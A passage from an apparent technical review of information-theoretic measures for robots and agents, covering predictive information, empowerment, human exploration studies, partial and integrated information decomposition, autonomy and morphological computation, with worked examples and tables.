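*Higher coordination with less control* reports that a joint controller for both wheels did worse than two separate controllers, even though it can do everything they can. To find out why, the researchers combined the two learned wheel controllers of a single robot into a joint controller and let it continue learning. It barely changed, and it kept its high predictive information and good exploration. The joint controller could therefore represent the better solution, but learning from scratch had got stuck at a worse one. At least for the single robot, the advantage of less control was that it made the better solution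 easier to find.

### Robots that never settle

Zahedi and colleagues' controllers gradually settled down. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, wanted robots that keep developing new movements, for which long-run averages make little sense. They defined a time-local predictive information, calculated over a short moving window and conditional on the state at its start. Their experiments used a window of two steps.

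Their rule adjusts the connections of a small neural network at every step. One part of the rule amplifies the network's response to small changes in the sensors, and another keeps the motors from getting stuck at full power. Together they make any steady movement less and less stable until the robot changes to a different one. The controller uses no random numbers, so the variety comes from how the rule, the body and the surroundings interact.

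The researchers left out the unpredictability term when deriving the rule because they assumed that the controller doesn't affect the noise. The rule therefore pushes only towards variety, and predictability has to come from the simplicity of the controller. The researchers argue that simple controllers usually produce predictable movement, but this is an assumption about the robot that the rule doesn't enforce.

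The first test used the Armband, a simulated ring-shaped robot with 12 hinges and six sliding joints, whose motors were too weak to hold it in a circle. Each joint had its own artificial neuron, which controlled and sensed only that joint. With fixed connections, the robot didn't travel any substantial distance at any setting. Once the connections changed fast enough, it began to roll. It climbed over obstacles, reversed when it hit a wall, and stopped when the experimenters switched the rule off.

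A simulated humanoid with 17 powered joints spent 40 minutes at a time in one of four places: on flat ground, hanging from a bungee cord, holding a high bar, or in a narrow pit. It sensed only its joint angles. When the researchers grouped the runs by how similar their network connections were, runs from the same place clustered together, even when the robot had started in different poses. A small number of combined joint movements could describe most of what the robot did over a few seconds. Describing longer periods took more, as expected if the robot passes through a series of coordinated patterns.

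Martius and colleagues avoid the word "learning" for this because the robot never arrives at a final behaviour. They suggest that a second stage of learning could build useful skills out of the movements, but they did not test this. Their method requires that a simple network can approximate how the robot's sensors respond to its motors.

### What happens and what could happen

The corridor robot and its two doors show how far empowerment and predictive information can differ. At the ordinary door, successive readings share 0.53 bits of information simply because the door tends to stay as it is.

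| Door and lamp | Predictive information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary door, any use of the lamp | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Light-sensitive door, lamp follows the reading | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Light-sensitive door, lamp lit at random | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Predictive information changes with the controller because it describes what actually happens, whereas empowerment describes what the agent could bring about and so stays the same whatever the controller does. Klyubin and colleagues also stress that predictive information includes regularities from any source, while empowerment includes only what the agent itself can put into the world. For example, a robot that watches a traffic light run through its cycle has plenty of predictive information but no control over the light.

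The drives therefore favour different behaviour. An agent that maximises predictive information has to keep moving, unless its surroundings vary enough on their own. One that maximises empowerment looks for a position that gives it many options, and may then stay there without ever using them.

Predictive information takes much less computation than empowerment. Zahedi and colleagues' robots estimated it from their own experience as they drove, and the estimate directly changed how they acted. As Klyubin and colleagues admit, empowerment usually needs a model of the world and a separate rule for choosing actions.

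### Evidence from people

Long before empowerment was defined, psychologists noticed that babies enjoy having an effect. In a 1979 study, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to the foot of three-month-old infants, who soon kicked to make the mobile move. In related experiments, infants kept acting even when they only glanced at the result, and they smiled when they caused the effect but not when it happened independently. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) takes these findings as signs that control is rewarding in itself.

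Their own experiments tested whether people look for empowerment when they work out causes. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The first always produced a star of the same size, whichever slot the original went into. The second had three slots and produced three sizes of star, with larger slots giving larger stars. The third produced the three sizes at random. The channel from slot to star size has a capacity of 1.58 bits in the second machine and 0 in the other two.

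Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and the participants had to make an extra-small star. The correct choice was the second machine's new slot, which 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults picked (chance was 33 per cent). When they had to make hats of various sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56 per cent of the time and adults 87 per cent. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine controlled a star's size while the star's brightness varied at random, and another controlled brightness while size varied at random. Asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of the children and 80 per cent of the adults chose the one that controlled size.

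These results show that even young children can tell control from mere variety. They are weaker evidence of a drive, because someone who has been asked for a small hat needs the machine that can make one, whatever they enjoy. The question closest to a drive was which of the first three machines the participants would keep:

| Chose the 1.58-bit machine | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| To make new things for work | 49% | 75% |
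| To get more things to play with | 31% | 59% |

For play, the children chose the three machines about equally often, and both age groups moved towards the random one. If empowerment were the main motive when no task is set, it should have been most visible in play.

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. They tended to create things that would be useful in further combinations, which the researchers count as seeking empowerment. Their measure counts future possibilities rather than computing a channel capacity, though the two are closely related in a deterministic world. The game also makes it hard to separate a drive for empowerment from the pursuit of a goal. The aim is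 to create new objects, which already gives players good reason to prefer ingredients with many uses.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared adults and children aged eight to 12 in Crafter, a game none of them had seen before. They played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average, and children more than 1,300. The researchers used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate one-step empowerment from the results of the actions each player had tried. In both groups, players with higher empowerment reached more of the game's achievements, as did players who visited a wider variety of states. Information gain, a measure of how much new experience the player gathered, was associated with achievement in adults but not in children.

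Part of the link with empowerment comes from how the researchers calculated it. They summed the empowerment of all the states a player had experienced, and treated untried actions as having random results. Players who get further and try more will therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whatever their motive. The correlation fits a drive for empowerment, but it would also appear if players were simply curious or good at games.

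### Empowering someone else

An agent can also act to preserve or increase someone else's empowerment. In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under their proposal, a robot should preserve a person's empowerment, its own, and the person's influence over the robot. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues, in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, described an assistant that increases a person's control over their surroundings so that it does not have to guess what the person wants. The 2024 method for assisting people without inferring rewards has the same aim.

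An assistant that tries to keep a person's options open doesn't need to guess their goal, which is its appeal, but without knowing the goal it can't tell the options they care about from the ones they don't. A footballer in front of an open goal needs one good shot, and a helper who keeps every pass available may get in the way. The designer must also decide which of the person's actions and perceptions count, and over what horizon, so the earlier problem of the remote control with 500 channels applies here too.

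A further difficulty arises when an assistant's actions affect more than one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) placed a second person in simulated grid worlds and found that an assistant that raised one person's empowerment could greatly reduce the other's influence and reward. Having the assistant raise both people's empowerment reduced the harm, but the person it was meant to help then received less reward.

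## Unique, redundant and synergistic information

When an assistant and the person it helps both affect the same lamp, the lamp's state may depend on one of them, on either, or only on the combination of their actions. Mutual information often can't distinguish these cases. It measures how many bits two sources provide about a target, separately and together, but not how much of that information they have in common.

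Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of the four cells of a two-by-two grid. One sensor shows whether it is in the northern or southern row, and another shows whether it is in the eastern or western column. Each sensor provides 1 bit about the robot's position, and together they provide 2 bits.

Now suppose two people want to know whether a door is open and whether a lamp with a toggle button ends up on. Both can see the door. The first also knows whether the lamp was initially on, and the second knows whether someone pressed the button. The door, the lamp's initial state and the button press are independent fair coin flips. Each person alone has 1 bit of information about the target, from seeing the door, and together they have 2 bits.

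All the mutual informations are the same as for the robot, but the sources are related differently. Each position sensor has *unique* information, which the other lacks. The two people both have the same bit about the door, which is *redundant*, and their second bit is *synergistic*, because neither has any of it until they combine what they know.

### What interaction information hides

In 1954 the psychologist William McGill introduced interaction information, which measures how much knowing one source, Y, changes what another source, X, tells about a target T:

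I(T;X|Y) − I(T;X)

It is +1 bit for the toggled lamp alone and −1 bit for two perfect sensors aimed at the same door, where one sensor makes the other unnecessary. Neuroscientists have therefore often interpreted a positive value as synergy and a negative value as redundancy.

But for the two people, who have one bit of each kind, the interaction information is 0. It is also 0 for the position sensors, which have neither kind. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, show that the problem gets worse with three sources, because pure redundancy and pure synergy can then have the same value. The interaction information is +1 bit if all three sources are copies of the target. It is also +1 bit if the sources are three independent digits and the target shows whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even, which nobody can tell without all three.

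### Four parts, three equations

Williams and Beer proposed to measure each kind of information separately. In their partial information decomposition, the information that two sources provide about a target has four parts:

I(T;X,Y) = Red + Unq(X) + Unq(Y) + Syn

I(T;X) = Red + Unq(X)

I(T;Y) = Red + Unq(Y)

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first shows that interaction information equals Syn − Red, which is why it can be zero even when both are present. Data determine the left-hand sides, but three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition. The equations then give the other three. Most proposals define redundancy first and require that no part be negative.

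Three simple gates show how much the equations settle by themselves. Each has two independent inputs, X and Y, which are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first gate copies X, the second outputs their XOR, and the third outputs their AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With Williams and Beer's definition, the parts in bits are:

| Gate | X alone | Y alone | Both | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
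|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (from X) | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

The first two results don't depend on the definition. In both gates, Y alone provides no information about the output, so redundancy is 0 and the other terms follow from the equations. XOR is also the rule of the toggled lamp, whose single bit James and colleagues attributed to neither the button nor the lamp's past alone. For AND, the equations require only that synergy exceed redundancy by 0.189 bits, and redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits.

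To choose a value, Williams and Beer first calculate how much each source tells about each outcome t of the target:

I(T=t;X) = Σ p(x|t) log₂ [p(t|x)/p(t)]

They define redundancy as the average, over outcomes, of the smaller amount of information that either source provides. An AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, always with X = 1. Seeing X = 1 raises the probability of that output from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit. For an output of 0, X provides only 0.082 bits on average, because X = 0 makes this output certain but X = 1 makes it less likely. Y provides the same amounts, so redundancy is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.082, or 0.311 bits.

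The two inputs to an AND gate can be redundant even when they are independent. When both are 0, either one is enough to show that the output is 0. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish this "mechanistic" redundancy, which comes from how the gate works, from redundancy due to correlated sources.

### Equal amounts of different information

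The position sensors show a flaw in this definition. Whichever cell the robot is in, either sensor's reading raises the probability of that cell from 1/4 to 1/2. Each sensor therefore provides 1 bit about every outcome, and Williams and Beer's measure counts this as 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then give 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, the same result as for the two people at the door.

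Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) raised this objection in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, using the example of two independent binary digits and a target that copies both. The digits provide equal amounts of information about it, but the information is different. They proposed an extra requirement, the identity property, which says that if the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources, which is 0 for the position sensors. They also constructed a measure that satisfies this property by comparing both how and how far each source shifts the target's probabilities.

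Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started from unique information instead. They argue that if X has information about the target that Y lacks, there must be a situation in which this information is useful. They imagine an agent whose reward depends on its action and the target. X has unique information if, for at least one set of actions and rewards, an agent that sees X can expect a higher reward than one that sees Y.

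Suppose two sensors report whether a wall is near or far, with both equally likely. One sensor is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. An agent with the better sensor can imitate the worse one by reversing one reading in eight at random, so it can always expect at least as much reward. The worse sensor therefore has no unique information. All of its 0.278 bits are redundant, and the better sensor has 0.253 bits of unique information. If the sensors make errors independently, there are also 0.105 bits of synergy, because an observer with both readings can judge how far to trust them by whether they agree.

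Such bets show whether a source has unique information, but not how much. To get an amount, Bertschinger and colleagues assume that it depends only on how each source separately relates to the target. They then consider every joint distribution Q that leaves both of these relations unchanged:

Unq(X) = min I_Q(T;X|Y), over all such Q

The conditional mutual information I(T;X|Y) equals Unq(X) + Syn. Rearranging the joint distribution can change only the synergy, so minimizing I(T;X|Y) over the possible arrangements removes as much synergy as possible. Treating the remainder as unique information also requires assuming that at least one arrangement has no synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues find this assumption natural because synergy should depend on how the sources combine, and looking at each source separately should not be enough to prove that it exists.

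In the AND gate, one can rearrange the probabilities so that the inputs are always equal without changing either input's joint distribution with the output. X then adds no information about the output beyond what Y provides, so the unique information is 0 and the other parts match Williams and Beer's. The position sensors allow no rearrangement, because the robot's cell determines both readings. Each sensor has 1 bit of unique information, and redundancy and synergy are 0, as intuition suggests. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that Virgil Griffith and Christof Koch reached an equivalent definition in a different way.

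### What the choice of definition changes

Much applied work uses a simpler rule, minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy equal to whatever the less informative source provides:

Red = the smaller of I(T;X) and I(T;Y)

Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, gave the main justification for this rule. If all the variables are jointly normal and the target is a single number, every definition in which redundant and unique information depend only on each source's separate relation to the target reduces to this rule. These definitions include those of Williams and Beer, Harder and colleagues, and Bertschinger and colleagues.

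Normal distributions can still contain synergy. One microphone might record a voice and traffic noise while another records only the traffic. The second recording alone contains no information about the voice, but it helps a listener remove noise from the first.

Outside this setting, the rule can give badly wrong results. For the position sensors it gives 1 bit of redundancy, like Williams and Beer's measure. It also can't assign unique information to both sources, however different they are. Riedl and Rosas describe it as an upper bound on redundancy. The data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a study that uses this rule also reports the most synergy that the equations allow.

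A robot in one of three rooms, each equally likely, shows how far the definitions can disagree. One sensor responds only in the first room and another only in the second. This is equivalent to an example from Williams and Beer, and all the definitions below divide the same 1.58 bits:

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each sensor | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
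| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.92 | 0 | 0.67 |

If neither sensor responds, the robot must be in the third room, which can't be inferred from either sensor alone. Williams and Beer count this as synergy, but under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition there is none, because each sensor rules out a different room and the combined result is just the sum of the information from each. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because both definitions are applied to the same probabilities.

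Researchers have not agreed on how to define these quantities, and mathematicians have proved that no definition can have every property one might want. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the competing measures and includes a proof that uses an AND gate. Suppose redundancy is never negative, is 0 when the target is a copy of two independent sources, and never increases when the target loses detail. The AND of those sources is the copy with some detail removed, so its redundancy would have to be 0. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure rises from 0 for the copy to 0.311 for AND, which violates the third condition. Williams and Beer's measure violates the second because it is above 0 for the copy.

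With three sources, Williams and Beer's scheme has 18 parts, including some for information that one source shares with a combination of the other two. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that these parts can't all be nonnegative if the identity property holds. In one example, the sources are two independent binary digits and their XOR, and the target is all three digits. No two digits share any information, but any two determine the third, so each digit shares 1 bit with the other two as a pair. That makes three separate bits, but the target contains only two, so some other part has to be negative.

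*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) finds two systems, each with three sources, whose information splits into identical parts under its axioms, although the sources provide different total amounts of information. Adding up the parts therefore can't always recover the total. Such theorems show researchers which combinations of properties to stop looking for, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares them to the proof that nobody can square the circle.

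In every nonnegative decomposition of two sources, synergy is at least as large as the interaction information, and redundancy can't exceed the information the weaker source provides. When these bounds don't settle whether one system has more synergy than another, a claim that it does needs a stated definition of synergy, and preferably a check with a second definition.

### From two sources to two targets

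A partial information decomposition has only one target. When two components of a system change over time, it can show which component held some information at one step, but not which holds it at the next. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues extended the method in *Beyond integrated information* (2019) and published a fuller version, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, in *PNAS* in 2025.

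Their integrated information decomposition classifies information twice, by how the two components hold it now and by how they hold it at the next step. Each time it can be redundant, unique to the first component, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. Mediano and colleagues sort them into six groups:

| Group | What happens to the information | Parts |
|---|---|---|
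| Storage | It stays where it was | Red→Red, Unq₁→Unq₁, Unq₂→Unq₂, Syn→Syn |
| Copying | One component had it, and now both do | Unq₁→Red, Unq₂→Red |
| Transfer | It moves to the other component | Unq₁→Unq₂, Unq₂→Unq₁ |
| Erasure | Both had it, and now only one does | Red→Unq₁, Red→Unq₂ |
| Downward causation | Only the pair had it, and now single components do | Syn→Unq₁, Syn→Unq₂, Syn→Red |
| Upward causation | Single components had it, and now only the pair does | Unq₁→Syn, Unq₂→Syn, Red→Syn |

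An example with two lamps, updated at every step, shows why the second classification matters. In one system, the second lamp copies the first lamp's previous state, while the first is random. In another, the first lamp takes the XOR of both previous states, while the second is random. In a third, each lamp is random, but the two match at the next step if and only if they match now. In all three systems, the present state of the pair provides 1 bit of information about its next state, but neither lamp alone provides any information about its own next state.

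The decomposition assigns the bit to Unq₁→Unq₂ in the first system, Syn→Unq₁ in the second and Syn→Syn in the third. Transfer entropy is 0 in both directions in the third system, because the only thing that persists is whether the lamps match.

The method needs more definitions than the original. Mutual information provides nine equations for the 16 parts. Six more equations require an ordinary redundancy measure, and the last requires a measure of information that is redundant both before and after. Mediano and colleagues mostly use a version of the minimum-mutual-information rule.

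Despite names such as "downward causation", the parts of the decomposition describe causes only if the probabilities come from interventions. When the probabilities come from recordings, the parts describe prediction, and the corridor robot's log gives the same decomposition at both doors.

Mediano and colleagues analysed recordings of heartbeat and breathing from 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*. Transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath, the opposite of what Schreiber found in his patient with sleep apnoea. The difference between the two directions came mainly from information that breath and heart first held synergistically and the heart then held uniquely. Pure transfer, the part that moves from one to the other, did not differ significantly between the directions.

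They also compared transfer entropy with a standard measure of storage, each variable's predictive information over one step, in 1,053 natural and artificial systems. Variables that stored more information also tended to send more, with an average correlation of 0.17. Both measures include copied information, which remains in one component and also appears in the other. When the researchers controlled for this copied information, the average correlation fell to −0.001. The main results also held with a second redundancy measure, so they are less likely to be artefacts of the first, but many other measures remain untested.

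Riedl and Rosas describe a 2026 study by Pedro Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that applied the method to large language models. The components were attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. Pairs of heads in the middle layers had relatively more synergy, and those in the early and late layers had more redundancy. Disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence that those heads are important than the decomposition alone. But the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule, so it may overestimate the absolute amounts of synergy.

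In *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026) define synergy first to try to avoid choosing a redundancy measure. For two sources and one target, they build two simplified models, each of which lets only one source explain the target. They then mix the two models in the proportion that best fits the true distribution. The synergy is the relative entropy between the true distribution and this mixture. A similar calculation for two sources and two targets gives Syn→Syn, and together these values determine all 16 parts.

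This removes the need for a separate redundancy measure but introduces another choice, because the original equations don't require synergy to be this particular distance. For the robot in three rooms, the formula gives about 0.02 bits of synergy, a fourth answer in addition to the three above.

Liardi and colleagues used their method on simulated brain activity. They took the wiring from scans of humans and 123 other mammalian species and kept all other settings the same. With human wiring, Syn→Syn was 12.1 standard deviations above the average for the other mammals. This result shows only the effect of wiring in one simple model of brain activity. They did not measure synergy in the animals' own brains.

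## Decomposing the influence of body, brain and surroundings

The two sources in a decomposition can also be an agent and its surroundings, with what happens next as the target. Researchers have used this approach to ask how far an agent determines its own future, and how much of its behaviour comes from its body rather than its brain.

The question of self-determination is older than partial information decomposition. In *Autonomy* (2008), Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues tentatively proposed to measure a system's autonomy as the information that its present state X provides about its next state, given the history of its environment E:

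autonomy = I(Xₜ₊₁;Xₜ|Eₜ,Eₜ₋₁,…)

A lamp that copies the position of a switch has an autonomy of 0, because the history of the switch already determines the lamp's next state. A watch in a drawer has an autonomy of 3.58 bits if it shows only the hour and all 12 hours are equally likely, because its present state alone determines its next one. This value seems high for a watch, but it fits the close relationship between autonomy and memory that Bertschinger (2009) describes, since a watch does little more than store the hour and advance it.

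The formula works when the system can't affect its environment. If it can, the environment's history may contain traces of what the system did. For example, a system and its environment might each be a single binary digit. The two digits are always equal, and in each run they stay at 0 or at 1, with equal probability. This could happen because the system keeps its digit and the environment copies it, or because the environment keeps its digit and the system copies it. The formula gives 0 in both cases, which is right only when the system copies. Leaving out the environment's history gives 1 bit in both cases, which is right only when the system keeps its digit.

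*Autonomy* recommends leaving out the history when the system fully controls its environment. When the system and environment influence each other, observed correlations don't show which is responsible. If the structure of the interaction is known, a causal version of the measure resolves this with interventions. For example, setting the system's digit with a coin flip changes its next state if the system keeps its own digit, but not if it copies the environment's.

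Synergy is harder to deal with. If the system is the toggled lamp and the environment is someone who presses the button at random, the formula assigns the lamp 1 bit of autonomy, although the whole bit is synergistic. *Autonomy* acknowledges that in such cases neither the system nor the environment alone is the cause.

The measure also requires a boundary between system and environment, which is not always obvious. One test case was a glider in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. A glider soon leaves its original cells behind, so researchers must decide which cells belong to it at each step before they can calculate the measure.

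### What the body contributes

Morphological computation is the contribution of body and environment, as opposed to the controller, to an agent's behaviour. The standard example is Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker of 1990, a two-legged machine that walks down a slope without a controller. Its gait comes from gravity, the angle of the slope, and the weight and length of its parts. An insect's wing is a less extreme case, because its shape in flight depends on the muscles as well as on the air and the wing's inertia and elasticity.

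Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, proposed two ways to measure this contribution. Both use the world's present state R, the action A and the world's next state R′, where "world" includes the agent's body. One measure is high when the action has little effect:

1 − I(R′;A|R) / log₂ (number of world states)

The other is high when the world's present state makes a difference to its next one:

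I(R′;R|A)

Both measures match the general idea, but they can give very different results, and Zahedi and Ay could not tell which was better. To settle the question, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, decomposed the information that R and A together provide about R′, using Bertschinger and colleagues' definition of unique information. They proposed the unique information from the world as the measure. Ghazi-Zahedi, Langer and Ay (2017), in *Morphological computation*, argued for the synergistic part instead.

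Five small systems show where the four proposals differ. The world has two equally likely states, and the action is a fair coin flip except in the last row:

| The world's next state | Lack of effect of the action | Effect of the world | Unique to the world | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies its present state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| copies the action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flips if the action is 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
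| is a coin flip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copies its present state, as does the action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the problem with measuring only the action's lack of effect. Neither the action nor the world's present state has any effect, so there is no contribution to measure.

The third row separates the other proposals. The effect of the world, I(R′;R|A), equals the world's unique information plus the synergy, so it also includes influence that requires the action. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh tested this in a simulated loop with binary variables, where they could adjust the separate influences of the world and the action as well as their joint influence. With only the joint influence, at the strength they used, I(R′;R|A) is 0.87 bits and the unique information is 0. They found this counterintuitive because their examples of morphological computation were contributions that cannot be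 attributed to a controller.

Ghazi-Zahedi, Langer and Ay instead treat morphological computation as a process that requires a close interaction of body and brain. The disagreement is therefore about the concept more than the mathematics. By the synergy measure, the passive walker does no morphological computation because it has no controller to interact with, which is an awkward result for the field's best-known example. But unique information may miss cases such as a soft hand around a fragile object, where the skin helps by making a rough command from the brain good enough. Researchers can report both parts instead of choosing between them.

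The 2017 proposal also calculates synergy differently. Suppose the world's present state and the action each push the next state towards one of two values, with equal strength. If they push towards the same value, the next state takes that value with probability 0.98. If they push towards different values, both are equally likely. Bertschinger and colleagues' decomposition finds 0.26 bits of synergy in this example, although the two pushes only add up. The newer measure compares the whole system with a model built from its parts. Here, a model that uses only the relations between pairs of variables reproduces the system exactly, so the synergy is 0. Ghazi-Zahedi, Langer and Ay found their measure more reliable than earlier ones when there is no synergy.

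The last row of the table is a problem for both decompositions. The action has no effect, and the world's current state alone determines its next state, yet the unique information is 0 because the action is a perfect copy of the world's state. The corridor robot at the ordinary door is a nearly identical case. If it always follows its rule, the lamp predicts the door's next state as well as the door's present state does, so the decomposition counts all 0.53 bits as redundant. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh note that their measure is correlational and suggest that it might benefit from causal information flow. Their measure also requires access to the state of the world, which an agent doesn't have.

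None of these measures can separate the body from its surroundings either, because R contains both. For the passive walker, they can't show how much of the gait comes from the legs and how much from the slope.

In *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) applied two measures of morphological computation to simulated hopping with muscles and with electric motors. They concluded that morphological computation depends on the behaviour and on the body's state, so it is not a fixed property of a body.

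Some researchers object to the term "morphological computation". Muller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What is morphological computation?*, examined four typical cases in animals and robots and found that the body's contribution was rarely computation in any useful sense. They consider it misleading to say that the brain offloads computation to the body, and distinguish bodies that make control or perception easier from the rarer ones that really compute. The dispute continues in *The body is not there to compute* (2025), a comment on an article about the computational role of information structure in robots. The objection affects what a high value means, but not the formulas, which measure how the world's next state depends on its present state and the action. For example, the present state of a stone rolling downhill provides plenty of unique information about where it will be next, even though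 the stone isn't solving a problem.

### Agents on a racetrack

If a body makes a task easier, the controller should have less to do. Langer and Ay (2021) tested this in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, using simulated two-wheeled robots on a racetrack. Each wheel turns either fast or slowly, so the robot can't stop, and it dies if its body touches a wall. Its two straight feelers detect only whether they are touching a wall. Langer and Ay varied the feelers' length from 0.5 to 2.75 units. The robot moves between 0.2 and 0.6 units per step.

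For each length, they recorded 20 million sensor and motor values from robots that moved at random. They then calculated behaviour that maximised the probability of being alive after two more moves. The method can end at a local optimum, so they started it from 100 random distributions.

Langer and Ay measured morphological computation as I(Sₜ₊₁;Sₜ|Aₜ), the effect of the present sensor reading on the next one, given the action. This is Zahedi and Ay's second measure, with sensor readings in place of world states. Langer and Ay chose it because a later numerical comparison had supported the version with world states, although an earlier argument had favoured unique information.

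Integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness, serves here only as a measure of the controller's complexity. The controller has two memory units, and integrated information is how much each unit adds to the prediction of the other's next state, beyond what the sensors and the other unit's present state provide.

As the feelers got longer, morphological computation rose and integrated information fell. Survival followed neither measure and was highest for feelers between 1.25 and 2.25 units long. It was lower when the feelers were too short to give enough warning or so long that they touched a wall much of the time.

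Langer and Ay conclude that an agent needs less integration in its brain when it can rely more on its body. Integration and reliance on the body clearly show opposite trends, but it is doubtful that the agent needs the integration. Integrated information was highest with the shortest feelers, where the memory units had almost no influence on the wheels. The same trends appeared in a version of the robot whose memory could not affect the wheels at all, and a controller with no effect can't be necessary for survival. Langer and Ay recognise this problem, so they also measured the information flowing from the sensors to the controller and from the controller to the wheels. Both flows were high for feelers of roughly 1.25 to 2 units. Robots with a working controller survived better than purely reactive ones between 1.25 and 2.5 units, so the two flows together are a better guide to whether the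 controller matters.

The measure of morphological computation also has a weakness, because it is high whenever sensor readings tend to persist, whether or not this helps the agent. Readings tend to persist at the corridor robot's ordinary door, for example.

*Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022) and Langer's thesis, *Information Integration in Embodied Systems* (2024), suggest that an agent needs a brain partly to learn how to rely on its body, even though the racetrack results also seem to imply that an agent well suited to its surroundings hardly needs one. In these experiments, the agents also had to learn an internal model that predicted their next sensor state. Agents with a more accurate model made more use of morphological computation and needed a less complex controller, but learning an accurate model took a more complex controller in the first place.

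Engineers can also deliberately shift work from brain to body. *Backpropagation through Soft Body* (2025) trained a neural network and a simulated soft body together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts both to improve the result. It achieved closed-loop control by building part of the trained network's function into the body.

### Following information through a task

Measures of this kind average over a whole run, but an agent may use information from its surroundings at one moment and from its memory at the next. In work published in 2010 and 2015, Randall Beer and Paul Williams studied a simulated agent that had evolved to catch or avoid a falling object depending on how its size compared with that of an earlier one, which the agent had to remember. They traced over time how information about the two sizes moved through the agent and was combined into a decision.

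They also analysed the same agent with dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time. An informational account might give the number of bits a neuron holds about the first object when the second appears. A dynamical account might describe how the first object leaves the neuron at a particular level of activity, which determines whether the second object tips the agent towards catching or avoiding. Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, describes the two theories as different mathematical lenses and thinks it more useful to ask what each one explains than which is right. The two accounts are compatible, but the number of bits alone doesn't explain how the agent compares the sizes, since many mechanisms could hold the same information.

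In 2020, Madhavun Candadai and Eduardo Izquierdo asked where an agent's information comes from. They defined "predictive information" as the mutual information between a neural network's present activity and a future stimulus, rather than between the past and future of a single process. They first compared two extreme cases. In one, 100 small networks had evolved to produce their own rhythm, which drove the environment. In the other, 100 random networks passively received the signals from those environments. Both groups had about the same amount of predictive information, even though only the first generated the pattern.

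To find where the network's information about the coming stimulus came from, Candadai and Izquierdo calculated how much of that information the network's present activity shares with its past activity and the past stimulus taken together. They then subtracted the part it shares with the past stimulus alone. The remainder came from the network's past activity, either by itself or in combination with the past stimulus. Swapping past activity and past stimulus in the calculation gives the environment's contribution. They repeated the calculation at each moment, using 500 trials per network.

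The decomposition identified the source correctly in both cases, but only near the start of a trial. Once the network and the environment had synchronized, either one predicted the next stimulus, so the information became redundant. The decomposition would not have distinguished the two cases in a recording that began later. The method therefore depends on disturbances, such as a stimulus that appears or changes, to identify the source.

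In the next experiment, networks of three neurons performed a task much like that of Beer and Williams's agent, but without a body. Each network received a first stimulus for 5 units of time, nothing for 10, and then a second stimulus one unit stronger or weaker than the first, and had to report which. A hundred networks evolved to do this, and the best one classified every case correctly. Random networks failed at the task but had about as much predictive information as the evolved ones. While the first stimulus was present, any network that responded to it also had information about the second, because the second could take only two values given the first.

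The difference between the evolved and random networks appeared during the delay. Both began it with similar amounts of information about the second stimulus, but by the end the random networks had lost much of theirs, while the evolved ones had kept theirs. Averaging over the whole trial hides this difference.

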